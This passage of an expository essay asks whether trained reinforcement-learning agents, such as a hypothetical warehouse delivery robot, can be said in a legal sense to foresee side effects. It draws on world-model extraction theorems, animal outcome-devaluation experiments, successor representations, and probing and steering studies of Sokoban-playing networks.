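The experiments in the same paper went better than its theorems would suggest. The main test used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move the arm's fingertip to any of four targets, with a reward for getting close enough. When positions and speeds vary continuously, as they do here, their theorem for such rewards requires targets that cover every dimension of the state. Four fingertip positions fall far short of that, and none of the rewards depended on how fast the joints were turning.

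The agent's values were rough, with an error equal to 57% of the natural variation in the true values. The model that P-learning extracted from them had an error of only 0.012% on the same kind of measure, and it covered the joints' speeds as well as their angles. However, an arm doesn't move far in a single step, so even a crude prediction might score well on that measure. Letcher and colleagues also trained new policies entirely inside the model. Those policies did almost as well as possible on three tasks the agent had never practised, including reaching a particular speed, which is better evidence that the model is accurate.

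Among trained networks of 42 different sizes, those that performed better on their four targets tended to yield more accurate extracted models. The rank correlation between performance and model error was −0.98. In a grid of four connected rooms, the number of goals needed for near-perfect recovery rose with the randomness of the world. One goal was enough when moves were predictable, four when wind could blow the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

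Another experiment used MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. One agent learned to reach four positions and another, four speeds. The models that P-learning extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. It also means that the two models share most of their errors, some of which could come from using the same extraction procedure for both.

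### Side effects that the reward ignores

The Reacher result bears on whether the delivery robot could foresee its side effects. If training on positions alone can produce accurate information about speeds, training on deliveries alone might produce accurate information about broken glass. Letcher and colleagues informally hypothesize that agents trained on a few narrow goals tend to encode an accurate model of all the *dependent* variables in their environment.

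The word "dependent" is an important qualification. The rewards in Reacher don't include speed, but where the fingertip will be in a moment depends on how fast the joints are turning now, so an agent that ignores speed can't accurately estimate its chances of reaching a target. By contrast, crushing the crate in the warehouse doesn't slow the robot or affect any later delivery.

Two warehouses could be identical except that the robot's crate breaks on 99% of trips in one and is made of steel in the other. If the robot's rewards never depend on the crate, the correct values and the best policies are the same in both warehouses. Training the robot on a hundred more delivery tasks wouldn't help an investigator tell the warehouses apart if the crate was irrelevant to those tasks too. The guarantees in both papers don't apply here because they require goals that depend on the result in question.

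Few real side effects are so isolated. Splinters might puncture a tyre, or the robot might have another job that involves moving glass safely. An injured worker would stop work across the warehouse. If each injury stops the robot for an hour, it loses 360 points. At a risk of one in a thousand, that lowers the value of the short aisle by 0.36, from 8 to 7.64. This difference can lead training to favour information about the side door. But many robots learn in simulators, and if the designers leave out the stoppage, the difference disappears.

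Value equivalence still applies even with the stoppage, because 7.64 would also be the correct value for an aisle with no side door that took 3.6 seconds longer. If the network did learn to predict something from the sight of the door, it might predict a long delay rather than an injury. Foreseeing a long delay would not be enough for wounding under section 20.

### A robot with one job

The delivery robot meets few of the conditions in these theorems. It has a single reward and takes no instructions, so an investigator cannot test it with the either-or questions. An agent that follows varied instructions comes closer, but the theorem would still require it to be good at some harmful goals, such as hitting a worker on more than k of 50 trips. If its designers had trained it to refuse such goals, it would fail the condition however well it could predict an injury. The environment also fails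 the requirement that every state be reachable from every other, because staff can replace a crate but cannot reverse a worker's death.

Success at one task is poor evidence that an agent models the world accurately, even when its designers built in a world model. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested agents with explicit, learned world models on three simple simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. Two of the designs, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, earned high rewards even though their models predicted badly, sometimes only a few steps ahead. When the agents worked from camera images, their predictions for the pole and cart drifted away from the actual outcome within 0.6 seconds. The models had particular trouble with speeds.

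This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, whose theorem concerns agents that are good at many deep goals. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training for a single task lets agents take shortcuts, or that the missing information might be in the agents' policy and value networks instead of in the part labelled as the model. If it is in those networks, an investigator who printed the explicit model's prediction for the crate could miss what the robot had learned.

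Even for a robot that meets every condition of Theorem 1, Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. They also decline to draw conclusions about what the agent *knows*. They are right to be cautious, because a lookup table that lists the best first action for every goal the investigator might set would also meet the theorem's conditions. She could extract the chance of a breakage from the table by asking her 51 questions about green and red lights. But when the robot is delivering a parcel, it reads only the entry for that goal, and the information about breakage is spread across entries it doesn't read. The extraction therefore can't establish that the robot was computing anything about the glass as it turned into the aisle, which is when it would have to foresee the breakage.

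Another limitation is that the theorem recovers the actual transition probabilities, which may differ from what a defendant believes. It can recover them because a competent agent's choices have to fit them. A robot with a badly mistaken model would make poor choices, so the theorem would not apply to it, but a person who wrongly thinks that a result is certain may still have a guilty mind. Richens and colleagues describe a variation in which the agent acts competently according to its own model, and the same questions then recover that model, whether it is true or false. That would be closer to what a court wants, but the variation assumes that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it, which is what a prosecutor would have to prove.

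## Behavioural experiments that change an outcome's worth or cause

Experimenters can test whether an agent has a model and acts on it. Psychologists have done this for decades with animals, which cannot say what they expect. They change an outcome's value or its cause without letting the animal practise its old action under the new conditions. If its next choice changes anyway, the animal probably had some expectation of what the action would produce.

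In the 1890s, Edward Thorndike shut cats in puzzle boxes and timed their escapes. The cats first clawed and bit at everything and got out by luck, then escaped faster over repeated trials (Blaisdell, 2008, *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*). Thorndike concluded that a good result strengthens the link between a situation and an action but is not part of what the cat learns, so the cat does not expect that result when it acts. On that account, the cat resembles a robot trained by a policy-gradient method, in which success makes an action more probable but need not be recorded in any other way.

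Edward Tolman disagreed, and in 1949 he and Henry Gleitman trained rats in a T-shaped maze with equal amounts of food at both ends, one dark and one lit. They then gave the rats electric shocks in a separate dark room. Back in the maze, the rats avoided the dark end. They had learned which turn led to the dark even though the lighting had made no difference to their reward during training, just as the crate makes no difference to the delivery robot's reward. Blaisdell cautions that studies like this one change the outcome itself, here by adding a threat of shock to the food, and so may have created a new habit instead of drawing on an old expectation. But the rats were shocked in another room, so they had not been punished for turning toward the dark end.

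### Pellets, illness and practice

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the standard version of the test, *outcome devaluation*, in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, away from the lever, they let some of the rats eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. They repeated this until those rats ate far fewer pellets. Other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When the rats returned to the lever, the ones that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed it less.

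The lever delivered nothing during this final test. If pellets had arrived, a rat with no expectations could have learned then that pressing now led to something nasty. Without pellets, both groups had the same experience at the lever, so only the earlier illness could explain the difference.

The result might still reflect a general loss of motivation, since a rat that has been ill may do less of everything. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla ruled this out. They trained each rat to press a lever and pull a chain, with one action earning pellets and the other sugar solution. After they paired one food with illness, the rats did less of the action that had earned it and carried on with the other. The rats had therefore learned which action produced which food.

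Practice can remove the effect. In a 1982 study, Adams found that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the illness, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before. The longer-trained rats also disliked the pellets, but their dislike no longer affected their pressing. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit. Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form because a well-practised rat works at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences any connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets. On his account, the number of repetitions is not itself what matters.

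Long practice doesn't always produce a habit. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that 44 rats with at least 100 training sessions still pressed less for alcohol just after being allowed to drink some, although changes in this sensitivity over time varied between rats. Similarly, a forklift driver's years in the warehouse are weak evidence of whether her knowledge still guides her.

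Failing the test doesn't prove that an animal expects nothing, either. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Half were made ill straight after a sucrose session and half six hours later, too late for them to link the illness to the sucrose. The next day, the rats that had been made ill straight after the session did less of the second action, the one closest to the sucrose, but just as much of the first. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sucrose again after being ill did less of the first action too.

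Balleine and colleagues infer that a rat must taste the sucrose again and discover that it now dislikes it before that dislike can influence the earlier action. (Rescorla found an effect without a second taste, but in his apparatus the rats' actions led more directly to the food.) A rat could therefore expect sucrose and keep working for it because it doesn't yet know that the sucrose is bad. Similarly, if a robot keeps acting as before after an investigator tells it that glass has become expensive, it may not foresee the breakage, or it may not have registered the new price.

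### Why stored values fail the test

Suppose a rat stores Q-values and nothing else. In the box with the lever, pressing has a value of 5 and grooming has a value of 1. In another cage, the rat eats pellets and falls ill, and the value of eating pellets there drops from 5 to −5. Q-learning updates only the entry for the state the rat was in and the action it took. The rat was not in the box with the lever, so the value of pressing is still 5.

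At the test, the rat compares its stored value for pressing, 5, with the 1 stored for the alternative, and presses. Nothing comes out, so with a step size of 0.1 the value for pressing falls to 4.5, and after another press to 4.05. A rat that was never ill goes through the same sequence, so both groups slow down at the same rate and the experimenters see no effect of the illness.

A rat with a one-step model stores the fact that pressing the lever produces a pellet. Before it touches the lever, it can combine this with the pellet's new value of −5 and choose to groom instead.

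Engineers could turn the manager's 4-point penalty for broken glass into a test of this kind by teaching it to the robot in a workshop, using crushed crates. When a Q-learning robot returned to the junction, its entries would still be 8 and 5. The test is well suited to oblique intent because it can reveal an expectation about a side effect that the agent previously had no reason to act on.

### Belief and desire

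Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a stricter standard they had proposed five years earlier. They hold that an animal's action should be explained by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the animal acts because it desires an outcome and believes the action causes that outcome. The *desire criterion* requires the action to change appropriately when the outcome's value changes, which devaluation tests. The *belief criterion* requires the action to depend on its causal connection to the outcome.

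To test the belief criterion, experimenters can reverse the connection between an action and its outcome. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger put chicks in an apparatus where the food bowl moved away faster than they could approach it, and came towards them if they backed away. A chick that understood the effect of its movements would back away, but Hershberger's chicks mostly kept chasing the bowl. Their running didn't depend on what it achieved, even though it looked purposeful.

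The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks did reach the food about 30% of the time, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson answered with a pigeon that had learned that a small light signalled food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked the light, and it gradually stopped pecking. Once it had stopped, the food returned, the light became a signal for food again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but the pigeon started pecking again.

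Allen and Bekoff also pointed out that no experiment tests a belief in isolation, because a failed prediction can always be blamed on some other assumption. Heyes and Dickinson agree, and give the example of rats that have learned to work for sucrose while hungry. When made thirsty, these rats don't change their behaviour unless they have previously tasted sucrose while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that the rats had no beliefs about sucrose. But Heyes and Dickinson think people are so ready to see beliefs, even in sunflowers turning towards the light, that researchers need to specify what evidence would count against attributing one.

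That is a sensible rule for robots too, but the belief criterion matters more for foresight than the desire criterion. A defendant can foresee a result without desiring it, so for a side effect the desire criterion is useful mainly for revealing the belief. The belief criterion is closer to what a court needs, since it distinguishes an agent that avoids the aisle because driving there breaks glass from one that just avoids glass.

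### Rare transitions in the two-step task

Devaluation gives one informative observation per animal, but a task that Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published in 2011 gives one on nearly every trial. A participant first chooses between two options, left and right. Left leads to a pink state 70% of the time and a blue state 30% of the time, and right does the reverse. In either state, the participant chooses again and may win money. As *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes, the chances of winning drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning.

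The rare transitions distinguish the two strategies. Suppose someone chooses left, reaches the blue state by a rare transition, and wins. A learner with stored values credits left and becomes more likely to choose it again. A planner values blue more highly and switches to right, which usually leads there.

| Last trial | Tendency with stored values | Tendency with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, win | Repeat | Repeat |
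| Rare transition, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual transition, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no win | Switch | Repeat |

In *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, each participant completed 201 trials, enough to estimate how strongly each pattern appears in one person's choices. Daw and colleagues found that people showed a mixture of the two patterns.

Planning brings little extra reward in this task. In the most extreme case, pink wins 75% of the time and blue 25%, so choosing left wins 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 60% of the time and choosing right wins 40%. The gap is usually much smaller, and the simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* show that planners are no more accurate than learners with stored values. Participants who look model-free may therefore know the transitions but not bother to use them. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* also raises the possibility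 that some of them are choosing whole sequences of actions at once.

The opposite mistake matters more for learned policies. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed in simulations that model-free strategies can look like planning under certain conditions. This can happen when the learner's state at the first choice includes extra information, such as where it last won. Over many trials, it learns that choosing right wins more often after a win in blue, and choosing left wins more often after a win in pink. It stores these values like any others. When a rare transition takes it to blue and it wins, it looks up the values for "last won in blue" and chooses right on the next trial. Its choices match the planner's, although it has not predicted where choosing right leads.

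Researchers can block the trick by occasionally swapping the transitions, so that left starts leading mostly to blue. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses such reversals because they break the long-run link between where a reward appeared and which first choice is right. The rule "after blue, choose right" stops working, but a planner that notices the swap can adapt. A learner whose state description included the direction of the transitions could store a rule for each direction, so the experimenter would have to keep introducing changes the learner hadn't practised.

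### Storing what will follow

Not every learner falls neatly on one side of this divide. In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed the *successor representation*, which stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state in future if it keeps to its present policy:

M(s, s′) = expected sum of γᵗ over every time t at which the agent is in s′, starting from s

With a discount factor γ below 1, later visits count for less. To find the value of a state, the agent multiplies each expected count by the reward for being in that state, R(s′), and adds up the results:

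V(s) = sum over s′ of M(s, s′) × R(s′)

The agent can learn the counts much as Q-learning learns values. After each step, it compares its forecasts from the old and new states and corrects the old one by a fraction of the difference. It does this for every possible future state, including those that have never earned a reward, and doesn't need to store where a single step leads.

For the delivery robot, let γ be 1 and charge each aisle's time cost at its midpoint. After enough trips, the counts for the two choices at the junction are:

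| | Short aisle, crate crushed | Short aisle, crate whole | Long aisle | Parcel delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose short | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| Choose long | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | −2 | −2 | −5 | 10 |

The short aisle is worth 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−2) + 10 = 8, and the long aisle −5 + 10 = 5, as before. But the robot now also forecasts, with the right probability, that the crate will be crushed, even though the damage carries no penalty. If the workshop sessions teach it that a crushed crate brings an extra penalty of 4 points, the reward in the first column becomes −6. The short aisle is then worth 0.99 × (−6) + 0.01 × (−2) + 10 = 4.04, so the robot takes the long aisle on its next trip and passes the devaluation test without a one-step model.

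When the robot works out its values at the junction, it also uses the forecast at the moment of choice, which is when the law requires it. If engineers calculated the values once and stored only the results, the robot would again have only the numbers 8 and 5.

A stored count can mislead about how likely an event is, because it combines probability with delay. With γ at 0.9, an event that is certain to happen seven steps from now counts for 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, the same as an event with a 48% chance of happening immediately. A court would treat the first as a virtual certainty and the second as a risk. An investigator with the complete and exact table could still tell them apart by calculating the one-step probabilities under the current policy, P. The counts satisfy M = I + γPM, where I is the identity matrix, so P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ. The robot never does this calculation, and its choices don't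 require it.

The successor representation adapts poorly to changes in what leads to what. Suppose engineers put the robot down at the midpoint of the short aisle, and it drives on to find the far end now blocked. It corrects its counts for the midpoint. Its counts for choosing the short aisle at the junction still predict a delivery, because it hasn't driven from the junction since the change. A robot with a one-step model could combine what it knows about getting from the junction to the midpoint with what it just learned about the far end, and take the long aisle.

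Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested people for this pattern in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017). Participants learned two routes, from room 1 through room 3 to room 5, and from room 2 through room 4 to room 6, with a larger reward at the end of one. They then revisited only the later rooms, where some found the final rewards swapped and others found the connections changed, so that room 3 now led to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. Both changes should reverse a planner's preference between rooms 1 and 2. A learner with a successor representation adjusts to the changed rewards but not to the changed connections, and a learner with stored values adjusts to neither.

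People adjusted to both kinds of change, but better to the changed rewards. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine a successor representation with some use of a one-step model. In a second experiment, people also did worse when a new reward meant they should choose differently partway along the route, since a different choice there changes how often each room will follow. Ordinary human foresight may rely partly on stored forecasts that become outdated. We would still say that a driver foresaw the broken glass if her expectation came from experience of that aisle rather than from imagining the trip step by step.

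### Trained networks in the same kinds of test

Neural networks with memory add a difficulty because they can learn their own description of the state. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, on many episodes of a two-step task. They then froze the weights, so the network could adapt only through changes in its internal activity. Its choices followed the planner's pattern. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning because slow training produces a network that learns quickly by itself.

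The result showed that a model-free training method can produce behaviour that is not model-free. It is weaker evidence that the network predicted anything, because a recurrent network could remember where it was last rewarded and act on a stored rule, as Akam and colleagues warned.

In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) made prediction necessary by letting their agents see the real environment only some of the time. When the view was blocked, a second network generated a substitute observation from the previous observation and the agent's last action. They trained both networks only on the reward the agent earned, and never trained the second network to be accurate.

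On a task in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it, agents that saw only 10% of frames still succeeded. A second network supplied substitute observations for the missing frames, and these had become rough predictions. New policies trained entirely inside some of these learned networks could swing up the pole in the actual task, although they usually balanced it only briefly. Agents that saw most frames didn't need the second network, and it learned no useful dynamics.

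The networks' predictions were patchy. In a grid of apples and fires, a typical network reliably predicted the next view only when the agent moved down or right, which was enough for the agent to do well. In a racing game, another predicted upcoming bends but tended to leave out the car's forward motion. Freeman and colleagues also point out that a cart can keep an already upright pole balanced with controls designed for an almost arbitrarily wrong model. Reward alone can therefore produce prediction, but mainly of whatever the agent needs, and the crate would be among the first things left out. The designers had also given the networks a component with the right inputs and outputs for a model, so the idea of a model did not come from training.

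Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues used a richer environment in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025). They built ForageWorld, a large simulated landscape with predators and scattered patches of food that run out, where agents see only part of the landscape at a time. They studied model-free agents with recurrent networks much as biologists study foraging animals, combining records of the agents' movements with measurements of their internal activity. The agents showed structured behaviour that resembled planning, although they had no explicit world model or special memory component.

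This extends the earlier results from laboratory puzzles to conditions closer to an animal's life, and it shows how much a graph of total reward can leave out. But an agent that returns to a distant patch would look like it was planning whether it predicts what it will find there or has learned to head for remembered patches when food is short. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would need to change where a familiar route leads, or penalise a previously harmless outcome, and watch the agent's first choice afterwards.

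Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested LeWM, which learns its model without reward and then plans with it. The other two designs they tested scored well despite bad predictions, but LeWM had no policy or value network to fall back on, so bad predictions lowered its score. High reward is therefore better evidence of accurate prediction in an agent that can't earn it any other way than in a model-free policy, which can always earn reward without predicting accurately.

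### Measuring content, degree and timing from choices

An experimenter can learn a good deal about the content of a robot's predictions by changing one thing at a time, as Colwill and Rescorla did with their two foods. If the robot avoids the short aisle after being told that crushing crates carries a heavy penalty, it may be predicting broken glass, or only a loud noise. Penalising only noise in one test and only breakage in another would separate the two possibilities. If the robot has been trained on many such announcements, it may have learned the rule "when breaking glass is penalised, take the long aisle". Moving the crate to the long aisle would test for this, because a robot following the rule would still take the long aisle, while one that predicts the damage would take the short one.

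The robot's choices can also show how likely it thinks it is to crush the crate. The short aisle is worth 3 points more than the long one, so a robot that expects to crush the crate with probability p should change aisles when the penalty for crushing it exceeds 3/p. That is about 3.03 points for a probability of 0.99 and 6 points for 0.5. A robot that gives announced penalties only half their proper weight would switch at 6.06 points and seem much less certain than it is. The experimenter can check for this by instead announcing a penalty that applies every time the robot enters the short aisle. If this penalty has to reach 6 points before the robot switches, its estimated probability of crushing the crate is 6/6.06, or 0.99.

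The method assumes that the robot chooses by expected points alone. If so, a robot that knows the risk of injuring the worker is one in a thousand should switch when the penalty for an injury exceeds 3,000 points. A robot that has learned to avoid large losses no matter what it gives up might switch at a much smaller penalty, and it would be hard to tell whether it was too cautious or overestimated the risk. But if the robot responds properly to the penalty for broken glass and ignores the penalty for an injury, however large, its makers would have good reason to think that the danger to the worker plays no part in its choices.

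*Timing* is the hardest to establish. A robot that changes aisles on its first trip after a price change must have used information about the damage at some point, but not necessarily at the junction. A robot running Sutton's Dyna-Q could have rehearsed the route overnight and lowered the stored value of the short aisle, then chosen at the junction by comparing the two aisles' stored values. Some agents trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban play better when researchers give them extra time before their first move. They are probably computing something useful in that time, but the improvement doesn't show what it is.

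The announcement can also create the foresight it is meant to detect, just as a question about the side door might create it in the forklift driver. Jurors who tried to infer a robot's foresight from its conduct, as they do with people, would have only its choices as evidence. On an ordinary trip, when broken glass carries no penalty, a robot that predicts the damage every time and one that would predict it only after the penalty changed both take the short aisle. Both might count as aware on the latent view, since both could have used the information. On the occurrent view, the difference between them could decide the case, but no record of their driving would show it.

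## Experiments on the internal workings of trained game-playing networks

Two robots with identical driving records can have networks that work differently. An investigator with access to a robot's network can check whether its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a camera picture and choosing an aisle, carry information about the glass before the robot enters the aisle. Researchers have done similar checks on networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban and on one that plays chess. They found information about particular events several moves ahead, and could often change what a network did by changing that information.

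### Reading and changing activations

To build a probe for the glass, the investigator would record the network's activations at the junction on a few thousand trips, label each recording with what then happened to the crate, and train a classifier to predict the label. Most researchers use a linear probe, which has a list of weights w_k for each possible answer k and gives that answer a score:

score_k = w_k · z

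Here z is the list of activations, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The probe's reading is the answer with the highest score. The investigator checks the readings on trips she kept out of training.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. Li and colleagues give the example of a network whose activations fall into two parts, only one of which the later layers use. A probe might find an accurate model of the world in the unused part. A large network also has so many activations that some weighted sum of them may well track a simple fact by chance.

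A world model found by a simple probe is *learned* if an equally simple probe fails on the network's raw input. It is *emergent* if such a probe also fails on the network's output. (A network trained to report breakages would be expected to represent them just before its output.) A model is *causal* if its contents help determine some aspect of what the network does. For example, when researchers held the neuron that tracks whether an Amazon review is positive at 0, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they held it at 1, the network wrote positive ones. Investigators can also train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. If that probe works too, the probe's success on the original network can't be attributed to training.

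The weights of a linear probe can also be used to intervene on the network. To try to make the network treat the crate as safe, an investigator can add the probe's weights for the answer "stays whole", w_k, to the activations z. This raises the score for that answer by w_k · w_k, which is positive. If the robot had been avoiding the short aisle because of the glass, it should now drive down that aisle. But any large enough change to the activations can disrupt a network, so she should also test whether adding random vectors of about the same magnitude has the same effect.

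An investigator can apply these tests to future events as well as to the present state of the world.

### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets. Walking into a box moves it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one bad push early on can make the level unsolvable.

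In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of network that plays Sokoban very well. Although it is model-free, DRC agents have outperformed agents with explicit world models at the game. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for every square, and it carries over from one move to the next. Each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from the square itself and its neighbours. Before every move the network runs through its layers one or more times, and researchers call each run a tick.

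*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a DRC agent with three layers and three ticks per move. It played on 8 × 8 boards with four boxes and four targets. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing a box off one, earned 10 for finishing the level and lost 0.01 at every step. After 250 million training steps, it solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen.

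DRC agents play Sokoban better when researchers give them extra time before their first move by making them stand still for a few "thinking steps". With five of these steps, a version with nine layers and one tick per move solved a further 5.3% of medium-difficulty levels, while a version with one layer and nine ticks per move gained only 0.8%. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, report a gain of 4.7% when a DRC network receives its first view of the board ten times.

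### Routes in the network's activations

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store a plan as facts about individual squares, and they built probes for two such facts. *Agent approach direction* records whether the agent will next step onto a square from above, below, left or right. *Box push direction* records which way the agent will next push a box off the square. Each also has a fifth value, "never", for squares where this won't happen again. The correct values are known only once the level is over, so a probe that gets them right during play is predicting what will happen.

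Each of the main probes received only the 32 activations that one layer stores for one square. With five possible answers, a probe had 5 × 32 = 160 weights, so it had little capacity to work out a route by itself. Most squares will never have a box pushed off them, so a probe could be highly accurate by always answering "never". Bush and colleagues therefore used F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that is high only if the probe finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. For box pushes, probes of the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 in each of the four directions. The same kind of probe, given the square's raw contents instead, scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

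One square of the raw board contains very little information about a route, so the comparison is fairer when both probes receive a patch of 3 × 3 squares. With these patches, the raw-board probe reached about 0.4 and the network probe about 0.93. By Li and colleagues' standard, the network had learned this information. The network outputs only preferences among the next actions and one estimate of value, and there is no obvious way to infer from these a push that is 20 moves away.

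Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its future actions in order, with a separate entry for each step. Even with 10,240 weights, probes that predicted these actions from the network's activations did only modestly better than probes that used the raw board. The network therefore seems to store where things will go but not when.

When the researchers drew the probes' readings on the board as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, a short route appeared first, ran into an obstacle, and was replaced by a longer one. The researchers picked these examples by eye. In a more systematic test, they made the agent stand still for five steps in 1,000 levels. The readings grew more accurate over the 15 extra ticks, as they should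 if the network was using the time to improve its plan.

### What the agent had worked out when it pushed

Another set of levels is especially relevant to when the agent foresees the consequences of its moves. In these levels, one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a dead-end corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor, which makes the level impossible to finish. The agent has to push that box out of the way first.

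Bush and colleagues built 200 such levels. The trained agent solved none of them in normal play, but it solved the vast majority when given thinking steps before acting. In a similar set, the number of thinking steps it needed to solve at least half of the levels rose with the length of the corridor, from zero for two squares to two for 10 squares and three for 14. In several of the levels with the longest corridors, the readings first showed a plan to step straight into the box and push it onto the target. Over the following ticks, a route grew backwards from the far end of the corridor to its mouth, and the planned push then changed direction.

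In normal play, then, the network could have worked out the problem but apparently hadn't when the agent pushed the box. Someone who would have seen a danger with another second's thought has not foreseen it. A court would wrongly conclude that the agent had foreseen the consequences if it knew only that the agent could solve these levels, or if it relied on the agent's success in 97.3% of ordinary levels.

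The researchers also supplied the missing information themselves by adding the probe's weights for "the agent will step here, into the corridor" to the activations at the corridor's entrance. The agent, given no thinking steps, then solved levels that it otherwise failed.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues' main interventions steered the agent towards a worse plan. They designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and made eight versions of each by rotating and reflecting the board. In another 200 levels, made in the same way, the agent could push one of the boxes to its target by a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short option.

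To change the agent's route, they added the weights for "never" along the short path at every step, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long path. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long path.

| Layer | Long walk, probe weights | Long walk, random weights | Long push, probe weights | Long push, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
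| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights had roughly the same overall size as the probe's. In the third layer, they redirected the agent's walk in 27.8% of cases on average, but the rate varied widely between the five random sets, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points. Some random sets evidently moved the agent off the short path almost as well as the probe's weights did. The third-layer result for pushes is clearer because random weights rarely redirected them. It also matters more for foresight, because it concerns what will happen to an object and not just where the agent will walk.

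The intervention was fairly forceful, since it suppressed the short route throughout the level. When the researchers encouraged the long route without suppressing the short one, they succeeded less often, particularly with the agent's own path. Making the change too strong also reduced the success rate, probably because it pushed the activations outside the range the network normally produces.

Bush and colleagues obtained similar results from DRC agents of other shapes and, more tentatively, from a network with no memory between moves. They also studied an agent trained on Mini PacMan, a maze game in which the agent collects food while ghosts chase it. Unlike the Sokoban agent, it showed little sign of storing its whole future path. After some experimenting, they could read from the network which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but they weren't sure which form of that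 information the network held. Sokoban suits the DRC design unusually well because the network's memory matches the board square for square and every push has only local effects.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the mechanism that produces the routes. They studied another DRC network with three layers and three ticks, trained on 10 × 10 boards. Each layer stores 32 *channels*, and a channel is a grid with one number for each square. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 *path channels* that hold the plan. A high number at a square in a "push right" channel means that a box there will go right. The researchers could therefore read the plan from the channels without training a probe.

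Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover the more distant future. If one box is about to move rightward through a square and another will later move downward through it, a long-term channel represents the later push until the first box has passed. A short-term channel then represents it.

*Plan-extension kernels* make the routes grow. A kernel is a small grid of weights that determines how the numbers on neighbouring squares affect each other from one tick to the next. In the "push right" channel, one kernel passes a high number to the next square on the right, so a route that starts at a box lengthens towards the target. Another passes a high number to the left, so a route that starts at the target grows back towards the box. Other kernels carry a route around a corner by passing the number from, say, the "down" channel to the "right" channel. These have smaller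 weights, so routes run straight where possible.

The same kernels also make the network backtrack. Where a route meets a wall, the network puts a negative number in the channel. The kernels spread it back along the route as they spread positive ones, which erases the last few steps and lets an alternative form. If two routes compete for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress one another until only the strongest remains. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes, and when they cut the connections between the two channels involved, both routes stayed active.

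These kernels contain part of a transition function. They encode that a push to the right moves the box one square to the right, and the negative numbers encode that the box can't go through a wall. The network therefore has a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, at least for the movement of boxes, although nobody designed it to have one. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of kernel in four other networks they trained separately.

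The network evaluates its options more crudely. It favors shorter routes because they usually connect a box to its target in fewer ticks, and it tends to choose the route that connects first. It does not add up the steps in each route. The network checks whether a route works, but there is no sign that it forecasts two complete outcomes and compares their values.

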